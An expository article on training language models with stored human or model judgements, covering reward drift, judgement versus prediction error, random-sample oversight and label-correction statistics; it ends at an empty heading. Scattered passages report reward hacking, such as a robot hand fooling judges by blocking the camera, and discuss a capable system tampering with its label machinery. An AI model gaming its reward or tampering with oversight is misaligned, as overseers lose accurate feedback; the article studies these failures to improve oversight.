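# Training on stored judgements in place of an unobservable target: bias and reward drift

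## How a stored judgement stands in for a target nobody can measure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Games have built-in scores, but in most useful work there is no direct way to measure how helpful or true an answer is. Developers therefore ask a person or another AI model to judge a sample of the system's outputs, store those judgements, and train the system on a score predicted from them. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first scaled to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and ChatGPT later popularised.

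A stored judgement describes an output of the system as it was when somebody judged it. Training then changes the system but not the judgements, so they become a biased sample of what the system now does. The score built on them can then diverge from what its designers wanted it to track. Reward drift is the growth of that gap as training proceeds.

The *target* is what the designers want from an output. The *judge* is the person or model whose assessments of outputs stand in for the target. The *policy* is the system in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. The *proxy reward* is the number that training increases.

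### Why the target is out of reach

The designers of a system that answers questions from the public want its answers to be true and to leave the person who asked better off. A machine can check some answers directly, by comparing an arithmetic solution with an answer key or running a computer program against tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers now train on such checks separately and use RLHF mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

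Many other checks would take too long. A pharmacist could spend an afternoon checking the literature to verify an answer about whether two uncommon medicines are safe together, but a training run produces far too many answers to check this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about video games, where nobody can comment on every move because a program may need weeks of continuous play to learn. Even unlimited time doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries had as long as they liked but still missed more than half of the critical errors.

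Sometimes an answer has to be rated before anyone can check it. If someone asks which of two jobs to take, for example, whether the advice was good depends on how the following year goes. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on chatbots that advise customers, observes that existing training schemes record the customer's satisfaction immediately and ignore how the decision turned out. This may reward a chatbot for raising the customer's expectations.

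The judge may also be unable to see what matters. If the system writes that it has consulted a court ruling, the judge can read the sentence but can't see whether the system did so. Casper and colleagues describe a physical example. People judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and the judges could not tell this from moving towards the object.

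Developers accept these drawbacks because judging is often easier than doing. Leike and colleagues base their proposal on this assumption, but they acknowledge an exception that matters for question answering. Anyone who can judge a bare "yes" to "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" could have answered the question themselves. They think judging becomes easier than answering again when the system has to explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to assess than to produce.

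### From sampled answers to a trained policy

The usual pipeline begins with a policy that can already follow instructions. Engineers give it questions and sample two or more answers to each. A judge then compares the answers, most often by picking the better of two. Each pick becomes a dataset row containing the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Lambert points out that the chosen answer was only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

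Companies commonly buy these labels from outside vendors. In Lambert's example contract, batches arrive weekly for six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early ones. He advises collecting judgements on answers from the current family of models, because different models write differently. Data often becomes outdated if a team cannot use it in training promptly.

The engineers next train a *reward model* to predict the judge's verdicts. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single number for a question and an answer. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, give cost as one reason for this step, because large language models need thousands to millions of pieces of feedback and a reward model can score new answers without consulting the judge again.

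Picks between pairs do not come with scores attached, so the engineers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton note, has served since the 1950s to rate players in board games and sports. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

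If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 0.4 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 60%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73%. Engineers fit the reward model by making its average loss over the stored comparisons as small as they can. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2.

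Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. To compare reward models, researchers have to choose a zero point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton shift each model's scores so that the initial policy's average score is 0 (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022).

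The labels cover only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and Chaudhari and colleagues mention one model with a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. That allows about 10^450 different answers of a hundred tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the answers in any dataset. Many different reward models can fit the same labels perfectly and score all other answers differently, and Chaudhari and colleagues argue that almost all of these models misrepresent the reward behind the labels.

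In the last step, the policy answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, usually without consulting the judge. Commercial systems are more complicated. In May 2025, OpenAI said it ran reinforcement learning on reward signals from various sources (quoted in Willison, 2025).

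### How far the policy moves

Engineers keep a copy of the policy from which training started, the *reference policy*, and measure how far the trained policy has moved from it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Writing π for the current policy and π₀ for the reference policy, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π.

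The divergence is measured in *nats* when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability. If the reference policy assigns a probability of 1% to an answer that the trained policy always gives, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

A *KL penalty* subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the proxy reward, so moving further from the reference policy helps only if it raises the proxy reward by more than it raises the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use one as of 2026. The rationale is that the reward model is most trustworthy near the reference policy, because the answers the judge saw came from around there. How much protection the penalty provides is disputed. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments it acted much like stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that the outcome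 depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare enough, the best policy under a loosened penalty can gain arbitrarily high real value. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while being worth no more than the policy they started from.

*Best-of-n* applies the same pressure without training. The system draws n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from the policy's own. Gao and colleagues compute the divergence between the two as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

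### Labels, reward models and scores

Three different things can sit in storage at the end of this process, and they age in different ways.

A label records what a judge said about a particular answer. The record stays accurate however the policy changes, but it becomes less relevant as the policy stops giving similar answers, and the judge might say something different today. A team that has kept its labels can always use a better method to fit a new reward model to them.

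A fitted reward model can score answers that did not exist when the judge gave its labels, which makes it much more convenient than the labels alone. But its scores for answers the judge never saw are extrapolated, and someone who has only the model cannot tell them from scores based directly on labels.

The numerical scores given to past outputs are the most rigid of the three. The companion code to Lambert's book, for example, generates and scores a set of answers to school mathematics problems once, and later training runs reuse this cache as long as the settings for generating and scoring stay the same. The cache saves a good deal of computing, but it has no scores for answers that only the changed policy would give.

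### Prediction error and judgement error

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Gao and colleagues quote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the number being optimized, which in RLHF is the proxy reward. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Under Goodhart's law, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new questions, but the proxy reward was not quite the right measure to begin with.

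It can be wrong in two places. Let T be the value of an answer by the target, J what the judge would say about it if asked now, and R the reward model's score, all on one scale. Write E for the average over the answers that the current policy gives. Adding and subtracting J splits the gap between proxy and target:

E[R − T] = E[R − J] + E[J − T].

E[R − J] is the *prediction error*, the amount by which the reward model's score exceeds the score the judge would give. E[J − T] is the *judgement error*, the amount by which the judge's score exceeds what the answer is worth. Suppose the question-answering system gives a fluent, wrong answer about the two medicines. The answer's target value is 0.2. The judge, who isn't a pharmacist, would give it 0.7, and the reward model gives it 0.9. The reward model's score is 0.7 too high, of which 0.2 is prediction error and 0.5 is judgement error.

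For any given policy, more labels or fresher ones can reduce only the prediction error. Every label records J, so even a perfect supply of them could at most produce a reward model with R equal to J everywhere, and the wrong answer about medicines would still score 0.7. The underlying problem, as Casper and colleagues describe it, is that reward models learn human approval, and people can approve of things that do them no good. Reducing the judgement error takes a different judge, or the same one with more time, information or help.

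The prediction error is also easier to find than the judgement error. A team can estimate it by drawing a few hundred answers from the current policy, asking the judge about them and comparing the replies with the reward model's scores. No such test exists for the judgement error when the target cannot be measured. Both errors are averages of signed numbers, so they can cancel. If the prediction error is −0.2 and the judgement error is 0.3, the gap is only 0.1, and removing the prediction error would widen it to 0.3.

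Much of the theory excludes judgement error by definition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) assumes a "gold" reward that nobody observes and defines it as the reward that encodes human preferences. Chaudhari and colleagues likewise postulate an "oracular" reward that governs the feedback people give. In both cases the target is what people prefer, so J equals T apart from noise, and the whole gap is prediction error. These results may be sound, but they don't cover cases where the judge is wrong.

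### Drift with a frozen reward model

The gap can grow even if the reward model never changes and no single answer becomes more overrated. Suppose the reward model scores answers that quote a precise statistic 0.4 higher than the judge does, and matches the judge on all others. These answers make up 1% of the reference policy's output, so the average prediction error is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and when answers with a statistic reach 90%, the average error is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, ninety times as large. A different zero point for the scores would shift both averages by the same amount, so the increase of 0.356 would not change.

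How far the share rises depends on the KL penalty. Lambert derives the policy that does best under a penalty with coefficient β. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the judge likes both kinds of answer equally, and answers within each kind score alike, the overrated kind leads by exactly 0.4, and the formula gives these figures:

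| Penalty coefficient β | Share of the overrated kind | KL divergence (nats) | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.059 | 90% | 3.8 | 0.36 |

All of this movement comes from the reward model's mistake, since the judge has no preference between the two kinds. A strong penalty nearly stops it, but would also hold back an equally large improvement that the judge did want. In practice, the 0.4 is also likely to grow. Casper and colleagues warn that reward models tend to be inaccurate on outputs unlike those they learned from, and that the policy will learn to produce such outputs.

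OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case of an over-rewarded habit spreading. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, and its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. These word counts show how far the habit spread but don't measure how much the reward overrated it.

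OpenAI noticed the goblins once there were plenty of them, and the example suggests why such errors are hard to catch sooner. About ten in a thousand answers from the reference policy contain a statistic. If a judge compares each of those with an equally good ordinary answer, the reward model predicts six wins and the judge will award about five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After training, about nine hundred in a thousand answers contain a statistic. The reward model now predicts 540 wins and the judge awards about 450, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

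## Judging a random sample of decisions: Christiano's proposals and their statistical form

Labels lose relevance as training changes the system, so a natural response is to keep labelling its current behaviour, but no team can label all of it. In the mid-2010s Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the 2017 paper that scaled up RLHF, asked how much a team could learn from labelling a small part. He did so on his AI control blog, and his posts also appeared on the website Arbital.

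### Why feedback belongs to one system

In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano concludes that when the space of possible outputs is large, feedback is effectively specific to the system in training. A rating describes only the answer that was rated, and another system will give a different answer. By contrast, a team can use a photograph's label, such as "dog", to grade any program's guess, because the label describes the photograph.

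His running example is a system that answers questions. A team could build a reusable database by having people write model answers for the system to imitate. But this gives every answer unlike the human one a score of zero, however good it is. It also forces the system to answer as a person would, so the system won't learn to use mechanical language where that would be clearer, or to admit ignorance of something any person knows. In a longer conversation, users may respond to the system's errors with detailed corrections that people rarely need to give each other, so the database has no examples of them. Rating the system's own answers avoids these problems, but people have to keep supplying ratings as the answers change.

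Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict the ratings, and using it to train the answering system while both continue to learn. The evaluator is then a reward model that keeps receiving new labels. He thought the idea was straightforward but hard to make work, and wasn't sure whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them. Comparisons remain valid when standards rise. An answer that earned seven out of ten in the first month might deserve four a year later, but if it was better than another answer, it still is. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a similar method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They update the reward model and the language model together as people's choices arrive, and report that they need far less data as a result. Their method also models how uncertain the reward is.

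### Choosing what to label after the decision

Developers of a learning system usually collect and label data, train the system, and then deploy it. Christiano notes in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that this can fail if the world changes after training, or if the system learned a pattern that held only in the training data. The usual remedy is to keep labelling data after deployment, using cases as similar as possible to the ones the system faces.

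*Counterfactual oversight* is a strict version of this remedy. The system makes its decisions, a random sample of them is then labelled, and the system keeps training on the labels. It is called counterfactual because the system should also make the unlabelled decisions as the evaluator would have wanted, had the evaluator looked. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a related arrangement, in which an AI acts on its own prediction of what a person would approve. The main danger there is that the AI predicts wrongly, and labelling a random sample can catch such errors.

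Suppose the question-answering system gives a million answers and the team can afford to label 10,000. The system commits to an answer. Only then does a computer draw a random number and send the answer to the judge with a probability of 1%, whatever the question and whatever the answer. Because the draw is independent of both,

P(question, answer | labelled) = P(question, answer | not labelled).

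Any average over the labelled answers therefore estimates the same average over all the answers, with only sampling error. If 5% of all the answers are bad, the team should expect about 500 bad ones among its 10,000, with a standard error of about 22. The share in the sample will fall between 4.6% and 5.4% about 95% of the time. This guarantee does not apply to labels stored from an earlier policy.

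If the judge reviewed only answers given on weekday mornings, training would reward good answers at those times but would not directly reward them at other times. If the sample is instead drawn after the decisions are made, and the learner cannot predict the draw, the system has no cue for treating labelled cases differently. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on the training data "really must behave well on test data". He considers such strictness unnecessary in most present-day work, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers for it. He wanted to know whether a nearly foolproof method existed with acceptable overhead, for use when systems become much more capable.

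### What the guarantee takes for granted

Labelling has to continue throughout training, because the equality above holds for whichever policy gave the answers. A team that stops labelling while training goes on is again relying on stored judgements.

The learner also has to learn well. Random selection makes performance on the sample representative, but that performance can still be terrible. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restated the scheme for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Dai warned that a system built with the methods of the time might perform very badly while still adjusting to a change in its questions.

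Finally, the judge has to evaluate the sampled decisions correctly. The Future of Life Institute, which funded Christiano's project, gives the easy example of a phone deciding whether to interrupt its owner during a call. An evaluator can read the transcript and ask the owner how the interruption felt. Chess is harder, because a weak player may criticise a machine's move and realise only later that it was right. Random sampling does not reduce this kind of judgement error.

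Dai also wanted the label to be independent of the system's output. If an oracle predicts what a person will say, that person should answer before seeing the prediction, or the prediction might be self-fulfilling. A judge who rates an output can't avoid its influence in this way, because they have to see it to rate it. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that even an automatic comparison with an independent label runs on a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with. Dai thought this risk was much smaller than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But he came to accept that training would have to produce a system that acted as if it had no influence on the label even when it did, which he found a rather unnatural thing to expect.

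### Rare disasters

A random sample estimates averages well but often misses rare events. Suppose 100 of the million answers are disasters, such as medical advice that kills somebody. With 1% of answers labelled, the sample contains one disaster on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The guarantee still holds in that case. Labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same distribution, but a difference too small to notice in 10,000 labels can amount to a hundred disasters in a million answers. If a sample of 10,000 contains no disasters, the team can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 of the million answers were disastrous. Cutting the chance of missing all 100 from 37% to 5% takes about 30,000 labels. The label also comes after the decision, so it cannot prevent the disaster it records. If disasters keep occurring and the team labels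 1% of answers, an average of 99 will happen before the first one it labels.

Christiano took up a version of this problem on 3 January 2016, in *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. He imagined a predictor that answers 100,000 questions a day as a person would, while a real person has time to answer just one of them. A day goes badly if even one prediction is unacceptable. He assumed that some good-enough predictor exists, and that the one in training loses to it by at most 10 bits in total over all the questions it learns from. (A predictor loses one bit to another each time it gives the true answer half the probability that the other gave.)

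On a bad day, the predictor does at least one bit worse than the good-enough one over the day's questions. All of that shortfall may come from a single question, which a random draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of selecting. A bad day therefore uses up on average as little as 1/100,000 of a bit from the 10-bit allowance, so random selection permits up to 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years of them.

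A team can do far better if it can tell which questions are most informative. Suppose the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and good ones make up at least a thousandth of the total weight. The team can then ask the person the question that most divides the hypotheses, and the answer will rule many of them out. Standard methods of this kind, known as *active learning*, limit the number of bad days to 1,000. Christiano doubted that any strategy could improve on roughly that figure in the worst case.

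But a neural network has no such list to inspect, which is what "opaque" means in his title. Asking the predictor which questions it expects to answer badly isn't enough, because some questions are hard for any predictor and the team can't see how the good-enough one would have done. Christiano left the problem open and acknowledged that it might be impossible to solve. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* refines his idea for a simpler case, in which a team has several separate predictors and knows that one of them is good, but not which. The others may be arbitrarily malicious. Questions on which the predictors disagree go to a human.

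If a team labels the cases where it expects trouble, the error rate among them overstates the overall error rate. To estimate the overall rate, the team can also label a random sample, or it can weight each label by the inverse of the case's probability of being selected.

### Rewards at a cost

Christiano called the broader training problem *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task many times and sees its reward on only a few of these attempts, or *episodes*, but every episode counts towards its performance. If judging an episode costs ten times as much as running it, judging every episode multiplies the total cost by eleven, while judging one in a hundred adds only 10%. The simplest learner would ignore the unjudged episodes. A better one would fit an evaluator to the judged episodes and use it to score the others.

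Who picks the few episodes? In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which Krueger and colleagues wrote in 2016 and posted in 2020, the learner itself picks them and pays for each. It chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards, and sees the reward of a choice only if it pays a fixed cost c. Its aim is to keep down

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c·Q_t) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the learner paid to see that reward and 0 if it did not. Unseen rewards count in full. Suppose a query costs 2 and the better of two options is ahead by 0.1 per round. Over 10 rounds, always picking the worse option loses 1, so even one query is a waste of money. Over 1,000 rounds it loses 100, and as many as 49 queries could pay for themselves if they reliably identified the better option.

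Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, extended the problem to tasks with several steps. If a corridor leads to a fork, for example, the learner has to walk down the corridor whatever it decides later, so it should query rewards only at the fork. If the fork comes at the start, every reward along either branch affects the choice, so all of them are worth querying. Their algorithm came close to the best possible result on small problems. In 2024 Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues proposed a general framework for tasks whose rewards the learner can't always observe. It covers tasks in which the rewards become invisible after a certain time, much as when a policy goes on training after its labels have stopped.

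Letting the learner choose which decisions are judged removes the protection of an unpredictable draw. Krueger and colleagues avoid the worst of this by defining the learner's objective to include rewards it never observes. If the objective counted only observed rewards, the learner would have an incentive to request judgement when it expected a high reward.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

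By the early 2020s language models could judge outputs for a tiny fraction of what people cost, which changed the practical question. A team could have a score for every output from a biased model judge, plus an expert's verdict on a few hundred. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines the two. The team averages the model judge's scores over all the outputs, then adds the average difference between expert and model judge on a random subsample:

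estimate = (average judge score on all outputs) + (average of expert score − judge score on the subsample).

The second term is sometimes called the "rectifier", as in *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024). The calculation combines Christiano's random sample with an evaluator that takes less effort than expert review. The expert labels provide an estimate of the evaluator's average error, which also applies to the outputs no expert saw because the labelled outputs were chosen at random.

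Suppose a model judge marks each answer as acceptable (1) or not (0), and its average over a very large set is 0.80. Experts label 400 of these answers, chosen at random. They reject 54 that the model judge accepted and accept 14 that it rejected. The average difference, expert label minus model label, is (14 − 54)/400 = −0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.70. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.02, ignoring the small sampling error in the large set. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.66 to 0.74, and the uncorrected 0.80 is well outside it.

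*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for yes-or-no labels at any sample size, however poor the model judge is, but a poor judge makes it less precise. The 400 expert labels alone would have given a standard error of about 0.023, so in this example the entire set of model scores adds only as much precision as about 125 more expert labels would. If the model judge had wrongly accepted 40 answers and made no other mistakes, the standard error would have been 0.015, and matching that without the model would have taken about 930 expert labels. The judge's bias is the same in both cases, and the estimate loses precision because of error that varies from one answer to the next.

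Any judgement error on the experts' part stays in the estimate, and the confidence interval doesn't widen to show it.

### Why the correction goes stale

The −0.10 in the example is the average difference for one policy's answers. Suppose the model judge scores long answers 0.3 too high on average and short ones correctly, and a third of the answers are long. The average difference is then −0.10. If training raises the share of long answers to 80%, the difference becomes −0.24. A team that keeps using the stored correction might see the judge's average rise to 0.90 and report 0.80, an apparent gain of 0.10 over the starting policy. The correct figure is 0.66, a loss of 0.04.

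The reported standard error would still be 0.02, though the estimate is now wrong by seven times that. The standard error measures how precisely the team knew the correction for the old answers. To repair the estimate, the team can draw a new random subsample from the current policy's answers or reweight the old one to resemble them. New labels are the safer choice, but collecting 400 at each of twenty points in a training run requires 8,000 expert labels.

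A change to the judge can also make the correction out of date, even if the policy stays the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model judge on answers to questions about videos. Prompts for such judges often include a few worked examples with the verdict "yes" or "no". The experimenters changed the balance of these verdicts while keeping the answers being judged fixed. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. A correction measured under one prompt could therefore be badly wrong under another. The paper recommends balancing the examples and checking the judge against people on each new set of data, because balance doesn't make its individual verdicts reliable.

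### Uses in evaluation and training

Most recent applications are in evaluation, where the outputs stay fixed during measurement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a constructed example in which a student adds a plain-writing mode to a program. The mode makes texts shorter and the model judge scores longer texts higher, so its scores show no measurable benefit. The student then labels 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them, and the corrected comparison shows that the mode helps. A single correction for both versions would have missed this, because the judge's error differs between them. The judge's error can also differ between a policy's outputs before and after training.

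*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people label single documents but the quality measure covers the whole list a query returns. Its tests include a public benchmark and an experiment on a live product.

Training is harder, because it changes the outputs that the correction describes. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to the *gradient*, the direction in which each training step adjusts the model. Earlier methods kept the gradient unbiased by giving the human labels full weight. The paper shows that the gradient's variance then can't fall below S/n, however many labels the model judge adds. Here n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the part of the variation in the human-labelled gradients that the model judge's gradients cannot account for.

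They therefore accept some bias in return for less noise. Let B be the size of the bias in the model judge's gradient. With unlimited labels from the model judge, the best weight for the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

and the expected squared error is a·S/n. If S/n is 0.01 and B is 0.1, the weight is 0.5 and the error is half that of the best unbiased method. If B is 0.3, the weight rises to 0.9 and most of the advantage disappears. So the method pays off when the model judge is already nearly right or human labels are very scarce. In experiments on models of up to 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, it outperformed earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label.

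When Frankel and colleagues fit a reward model, the pairs of answers come from a fixed set, so the correction can't become outdated during fitting. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers at every step, so they recompute B, S and the weight each time from new answers scored by both the model judge and a trusted source. If people are the trusted source, this meets Christiano's condition that labelling continue. A reward model anchored to human labels can also be the trusted source, which is much cheaper, but if it stays fixed, its own errors can grow as the policy changes, and the correction will not detect them.

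## Labels gathered once or throughout training: Atari games and simulated robots

Robotics researchers ran into the problem of a changing policy before RLHF existed. In *imitation learning*, a system learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of what the expert saw and did. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings rarely show how to steer back. When the learner makes a small steering error, it sees a view that isn't in its training data, and its next action is likely to be worse.

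### Why errors compound on an unfamiliar path

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares two ways of using the expert. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

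The square appears because one error can spoil every step after it. A car that leaves the road and never returns loses all its remaining steps. It can leave at any of T steps, and it then loses about T/2 steps on average. With an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in a drive of 100 and 18.8 in a drive of 200.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner got into. The learner then trains on all the answers and earlier recordings collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner now departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

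We can see why by starting with a drive that the expert does alone and handing it to the learner one step at a time. The learner first takes step 1 and the expert does the rest, then the learner takes steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each handover changes one action, which matters only if the two disagree at that point, and the resulting loss is then at most u. The average probability of disagreement is ε, so T handovers lose at most uTε on average. If the expert needs five steps to get back on the road, u is 5, and the 100-step drive loses at most half a step on average.

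The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. The learner must also be able to copy the expert in every situation it reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the learners does almost as well on its own path as the best single policy does on all the collected situations.

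### Three processes running at once

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do, but a person who does not know how to control a one-legged robot can still recognise a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this kind of recognition to train systems on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano had argued on his blog that people should give feedback on the behaviour of the system being trained, and the method does this by collecting feedback during training.

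Three processes run in parallel. The first trains the policy on the reward model's score. The second picks pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The third fits the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far and passes the updated model back to the first.

The judges made 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. They typically spent three to five seconds on each, so a run needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

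On the robot tasks, training on 700 labels came close to matching training on the true reward. The Atari results varied more. In the driving game Enduro, the system did better with human labels than the comparison system did with the game's score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

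Labelling slowed as training went on. In the Atari runs, the judges first compared 500 pairs from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate then fell to about half after 5 million frames and a quarter after 15 million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early and left some labels for behaviour that appeared later. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give enough weight to new ones, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels it had dropped the oldest 2,500.

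Christiano and colleagues chose the clips by training three reward models and sending the judge the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found it no better than choosing at random and went back to random selection.

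### What happened when all the labels came first

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. In separate versions, they chose queries at random, used one reward model instead of a group, removed a penalty that discourages overfitting, cut the robot clips to a single time step, and replaced comparisons with numerical scores. In another version, they gathered all the labels at the start of training.

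In these tests, a program judged the clips by choosing the one that had earned the higher reward in the underlying task. If that reward counts as the target, the labels contain no judgement error. The robot curves average five runs with 700 labels each. The Atari curves average three runs with 5,500 labels, except for the version given all its labels at the start, which had 5,000.

Single-step clips did much worse than longer ones for the same number of comparisons. Numerical scores did much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, while in Atari neither was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues singled out the poor performance of the version that used only labels gathered early in training. The paper shows its results as curves and doesn't give a number for how much worse that version did.

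Pong is the clearest example. A player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by letting it past their own. When trained only on early labels, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that kept repeating the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a change in the situations the policy visits, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. An untrained policy loses nearly every point in Pong, so its clips show many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model fitted to them can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. Suppose it gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. A policy that returns every ball without ever scoring then gets a total of 0, the same as one that wins 21–0, so further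 training on this reward does not encourage the policy to win points. If labelling continues, the judge will see the improved policy win a few points and will prefer those clips.

The paper concludes that feedback generally needs to be gathered throughout training. Having 500 fewer labels is unlikely to explain the poor Atari results, but there were only three runs per game, and the test was unusually hard for stored labels. Those labels were based on the play of a policy that pressed buttons at random, whereas a language model can already write competent answers when its judges first see them.

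### Outdated scores in a replay buffer

Stored scores cause a separate problem. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from it repeatedly, so they need much less interaction with the environment. Each entry normally includes the reward received at the time. If the rewards come from a reward model that changes during training, the buffer contains scores from several versions of it.

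Suppose an early reward model gave a reward of 0.8 to a lunge that lands a robot on its back. The current model gives the lunge 0.1 and an ordinary step 0.5. If the buffer still records 0.8 for the lunge, the policy will learn to prefer the lunge, even though the current model scores the step higher.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using algorithms that learn only from recent experience, though these need much more of it. Ibarz and colleagues left rewards out of the buffer and computed them from the reward model when needed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the rewards but recomputed all of them after each update of the reward model. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,400 comparisons from a scripted judge and ten runs, and found that recomputing significantly improved performance. Letting the robot explore a wide range of movements before the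 first comparison improved it further, probably because the judge then had more varied behaviour to compare.

Recomputing makes all the scores consistent with the latest reward model without extra work from the judge, but it adds no information about what the judge wants. If the Pong reward model has never learned that winning points is good, recomputing will give every won point in the buffer the same wrong score of 0. It can't correct judgement error either.

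### The first test on language models

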